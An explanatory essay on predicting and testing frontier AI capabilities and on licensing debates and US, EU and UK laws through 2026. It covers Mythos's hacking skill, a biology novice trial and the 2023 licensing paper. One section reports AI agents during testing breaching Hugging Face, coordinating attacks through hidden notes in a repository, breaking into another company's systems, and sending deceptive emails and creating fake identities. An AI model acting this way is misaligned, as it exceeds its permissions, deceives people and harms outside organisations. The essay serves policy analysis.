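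The size of the jump depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploiting flaws, and puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

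Of the three senses of "unexpected", this case best fits an unpredicted capability, but only partly. Hacking skill had been rising for some time. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the best models completed an average of 1.7 steps on AISI's company network in August 2024 and 9.8 in February 2026. A forecaster who extended Epoch AI's trend would have expected roughly Mythos's level of skill at exploiting flaws, but around November instead of April. Carlini and colleagues themselves called the trajectory clear. The forecaster would still have been wrong about the date, and seven months is a long time for anyone who has to repair software before attackers get the same tools.

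Anthropic found Mythos's hacking skill before any general release. Carlini and colleagues brought it out with a short instruction and simple supporting software from their earlier work, so no later technique was needed to unlock it. This suggests that testing before release can work even when prediction has fallen short.

Hacking is relatively easy to test, though, because it has clear signs of success, such as a program crashing or a model obtaining a secret file. Testers can run thousands of attempts on isolated computers and check the results automatically, which they can't do with a biological weapon.

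### When tests overstate danger

A model that scores high on a biology benchmark may still not help a beginner do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models give beginners this help. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

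Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The models had done well on biology benchmarks, but they often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific materials for one of the tasks. Beginners may not have been able to tell that these answers were wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

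The result does not rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and got further through the procedures. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

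This result is also a lower bound on how much the models could help. The participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image to them. More practised users might have got more out of the same models, and newer models might give more help. Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Still, the study is good evidence that a regulator who used the benchmark scores to judge what novices could do in 2025 would have overestimated the danger.

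### Skills that come to light later

It is hard to prove that tests missed a dangerous capability. Someone must have published the original negative result, and the later discovery must not be due simply to a new technique or a changed model.

Mythos is a partial example. In testing before deployment, it could not complete AISI's second simulated network, which represents an industrial control system. AISI later received a newer version, which completed both networks. Epoch AI reports that this version succeeded on the second network in 3 of 10 attempts, and identifies it as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. AISI's first published result therefore understated the capabilities of the model those partners were using. Better elicitation alone would not have fixed this error, because AISI had tested an earlier version of a model that was still improving.

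Older models may provide another example. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos's discoveries. If so, part of the skill was publicly available before Mythos drew attention to it. But recognising a flaw that someone else has located is easier than finding it in a large program, and the claim does not cover turning flaws into attacks, where Mythos made its clearest advance. Neither example is a severe danger that surprised a developer after general release.

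### When models pass every test

Some tests have also become too easy for the newest models. Mythos solved all 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, which come from a public set of hacking problems. It also passed Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on automated AI research tasks. Failure on those research tasks used to be evidence that a model could not greatly speed up AI development, but they can't provide that reassurance about a model that passes. AISI expects its undefended test networks to become too easy as well, and plans to build networks with active monitoring and defences.

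Anthropic has had to rely more on trends across models and on the opinions of its staff. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic concluded that Mythos could not replace such an employee, but admitted that these judgements are increasingly subjective. It also disclosed that it had found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all. On known chemical and biological weapons, the company found it hard to say whether Mythos could significantly help people with basic technical training, but applied its strong safeguards anyway.

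## From hidden capabilities to licensing: objections and laws

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that someone should check a model before its release, because the developer may not know what it can do and nobody can reliably take back a released model. This argument can lead to three different rules, each of which also depends on a premise that the evidence on prediction and testing does not establish by itself.

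The mildest rule would require developers to test their models before release. This is justified only if tests find enough dangers to be worth their cost and some developers would be likely to skip them otherwise. Anthropic's discovery of Mythos's hacking skill supports the first condition. The second is harder to judge because the leading American companies already test voluntarily.

A stronger rule would require outsiders to do the testing. This makes sense if developers' own results are unreliable, perhaps because a company that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results favourably. Outsiders also need enough access to the models. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, companies sometimes give CAISI, the US government's testing centre, versions of their models with weaker safeguards, so that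 refusals do not hide what the models can do.

The strongest rule would let a government refuse permission to release a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. A regulator requires tests and uses the results to decide whether the company may release the model. Supporters have to believe that companies would sometimes release a model despite worrying results and that penalties afterwards would come too late. They also have to believe that officials would decide better than companies do, by enough to make up for delaying useful models. No finding about AI models can establish this last claim, because it is about governments.

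### Regulating models or their uses

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, replied with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) within days of the paper's release. He quoted the paper's central sentence about testing before deployment and called it a non-sequitur. He argued that a model only turns numbers into other numbers, so it harms nobody until someone uses it, and developing one cannot be harmful. He wanted the law to regulate uses instead, for example by holding people liable for harm they cause, requiring disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and securing equipment such as DNA printers.

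The charge of faulty logic is mistaken, because the sentence is about testing before deployment, when the public starts to use a model. Howard's alternative deserves more attention. If society could secure every dangerous piece of equipment, a model's capabilities would matter less, and the 2023 paper itself recommended that companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. But people have to know what needs securing. Howard expected AI to help with this, since a model can't exploit a weakness that it can't identify. Mythos partly supports his view, because it found many software flaws for companies to repair. However, Anthropic had to hold the model back while they repaired them, and a developer who released such a model before the flaws were repaired would have given attackers the same tool.

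Howard's other objection was about power. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe in everyone's hands, so he expected regulators to leave the public with a restricted service while employees of a few companies kept the full model. Those companies could use the full model to build the next one faster, and everyone else would have a reason to steal the full model. A board that decided who may build the most powerful technology would also be an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator.

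Anderljung and colleagues had listed most of these dangers among their uncertainties. They suggested subsidies to help small developers comply, action against companies that abuse their dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators take jobs in the industry. These measures might limit the damage, but none would address Howard's main complaint, that the public would not get the full model. The open models he prefers also have a serious drawback, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

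### Can anyone enforce a licence?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had rejected licensing a month before the paper came out, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They wrote that malicious developers could ignore the rule, and that catching them by monitoring data centres would become harder as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open language models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train, using 384 specialised chips for two months. They thought licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most. They also argued that it would protect established companies from competition and leave thousands of applications dependent on the same model, with the same security flaws.

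They are right that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reach. But the most capable models usually need a great deal of compute, so at first only a few companies can build them, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the firms supplying the computers could notice such large training runs. A delay of a few years may also be useful if people spend it repairing software or preparing other defences. Whether the delay justifies less competition depends partly on how severe the hidden dangers are, which a regulator would not know.

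### Approval based on imperfect tests

Unexpected capabilities are a problem for licensing because a regulator who relies on tests cannot stop a danger that the tests miss. Carpenter and Ezell show that drug regulators have a much easier task. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and regulators have well-established ways to measure the damage and estimate how likely it is. With frontier AI, people may be unable even to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. Financial regulators had similar trouble before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

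A drug also remains the same molecule after approval, but users can fine-tune a model or build it into new software, so what people use may differ from what the regulator approved.

This difficulty matters more when a dangerous skill is undetected or unlocked later, because the regulator will then approve the model by mistake. If tests reveal an unpredicted skill, as with Mythos, the regulator can act on it. Requiring approval might still help indirectly. Carpenter and Ezell note that companies test more when the regulator's standard is higher than their own, and that they have reason to behave well if their next product will need approval too.

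A regulator could also treat uncertainty as a reason for restrictions, as in the second risk level of the 2023 paper. It could then act without finding a specific danger. But it would need a rule for how much uncertainty is too much, since otherwise it could refuse almost any new model.

Drug regulators deal with late surprises by requiring further studies and withdrawing some products. They have a poor record of getting the studies done. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. As for withdrawal, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. This would hardly work for copies that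 other people had already downloaded.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove products already on sale. Congress added review before sale in the 1930s and did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Regulators could similarly start with lighter AI rules and learn from them what to measure. As Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the weakness of this gradual approach is that the worst accidents may be hard to recover from.

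### Dangers before release

Another criticism was that the 2023 paper was too timid, because it recommended licensing only half-heartedly and relied on punishing violations even though a single violation could be catastrophic. Anderljung replied that he favoured stronger versions of the paper's proposals, and suggested that cloud companies could check whether large customers had a licence. But he was wary of imposing requirements that were still so undeveloped. He added that having many co-authors from different organisations often weakens a paper's recommendations, but he thought the broad coalition was worth it.

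The case for covering models before release has since become stronger. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes several incidents during testing:

- OpenAI's researchers traced a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to agents involved in evaluating an unreleased model. After struggling with security tasks in May 2026, the agents began leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, and later shared partial attacks and divided up the work.
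- A Meta model gained internet access during a hacking test because a contractor had set up the test wrongly. It then broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes.
- AISI, the UK institute that tested Mythos, recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its July tests of two newer models. They included sending deceptive emails and creating fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards.

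Testing a model involves using it, so these incidents undermine Howard's claim that development cannot be harmful. They also complicate the case for mandatory testing, because more tests of dangerous skills create more chances for such accidents unless testers isolate the models properly.

A licence that applied only at public release would have come too late for OpenAI's unreleased model. Anderljung and colleagues had already suggested development licences, partly because companies use models internally before releasing them. They compared such licences to the special certificates that the United States requires for testing experimental aircraft.

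### Compute as a substitute for prediction

A rule that governs development has to identify the models it covers before anyone knows what they can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested using training compute instead of a forecast of capabilities. A regulator could presume that any foundation model trained with more than, say, 10²⁶ FLOP might be dangerous, and exempt those below. Developers generally plan their compute before training starts, so they would know in advance whether the rule applied. A company that could afford that much compute, which then cost around $100 million, could probably afford to comply.

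President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) used the same figure that October. The version of the paper that most people now read came out after the order, but the figure was already in the original July version, so it did not come from the order. These dates alone do not establish that the White House took the figure from the paper.

Compute becomes a worse guide to capability over time, because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and suggests lowering the threshold according to how new models perform on standard tests. It also notes that someone could further train an open model that falls just below the threshold. Better prompts and tools are harder to deal with, because they add nothing to training compute.

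Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that lawmakers regulate companies instead, selecting them by features such as their spending on AI research. Such a rule could cover a company's internal models and safety practices as well as its products. But it could miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

### Laws without a veto

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues later cited the hearing in their paper. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework in which an independent body would license developers of advanced models, but Congress did not enact it.

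The main measures since then have relied on testing, reporting and disclosure. None requires a developer to obtain a licence.

| Measure | Main trigger | What it asks of developers | Government power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Report training activities and safety test results | No veto |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, for the strictest duties on general-purpose models | Evaluate models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | No advance approval, but the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
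| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | Follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and not release it if the risk is unreasonable | No advance approval, but the state could sue |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | No veto |
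| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Hacking skill on a classified benchmark | Give the government early access, voluntarily | No veto |

The EU law comes closest to the mandatory testing that the 2023 argument supports, though this doesn't show that the paper influenced the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because a law aimed at the largest models could give false reassurance about smaller ones. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but added a test of company size, which moves it somewhat towards regulating companies. It also requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

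### Voluntary review and the bills of 2026

SecureWorld reports that by May 2026 every major American frontier developer had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that President Trump withdrew a draft order that month, citing its longer review period among other concerns.

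Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials could therefore see a model even before a restricted release like Mythos's. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

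The director of the National Security Agency uses the classified benchmark to decide which models are covered. This avoids relying on compute, which is becoming a poorer guide to capabilities. But someone now has to test a model to find out whether the testing arrangements apply to it, and a hacking benchmark will not reveal an unexpected skill in biology.

The administration presented the resulting framework to leading companies in August but did not publish it. Nolan's sources said that it appears to leave out open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. But companies would reportedly have to limit their own employees' access during the review, which would reduce the risk from internal use for those weeks.

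Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The concerns that Howard, Kapoor and Narayanan raised about established companies therefore apply even to a voluntary scheme, if approval becomes valuable enough.

In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let the government block models and would override state AI laws. The proposals described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) would also let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

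By early December there were three more proposals in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Both it and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations for testing. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

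The draft SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside companies to examine models before internal or public deployment. CAISI could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which resembles the 2023 paper's advice to avoid large jumps between models. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. In the meantime, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

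The UK has put more weight on technical testing than on the power to block releases. AISI examines models by agreement with their developers, and it was set up without that power.
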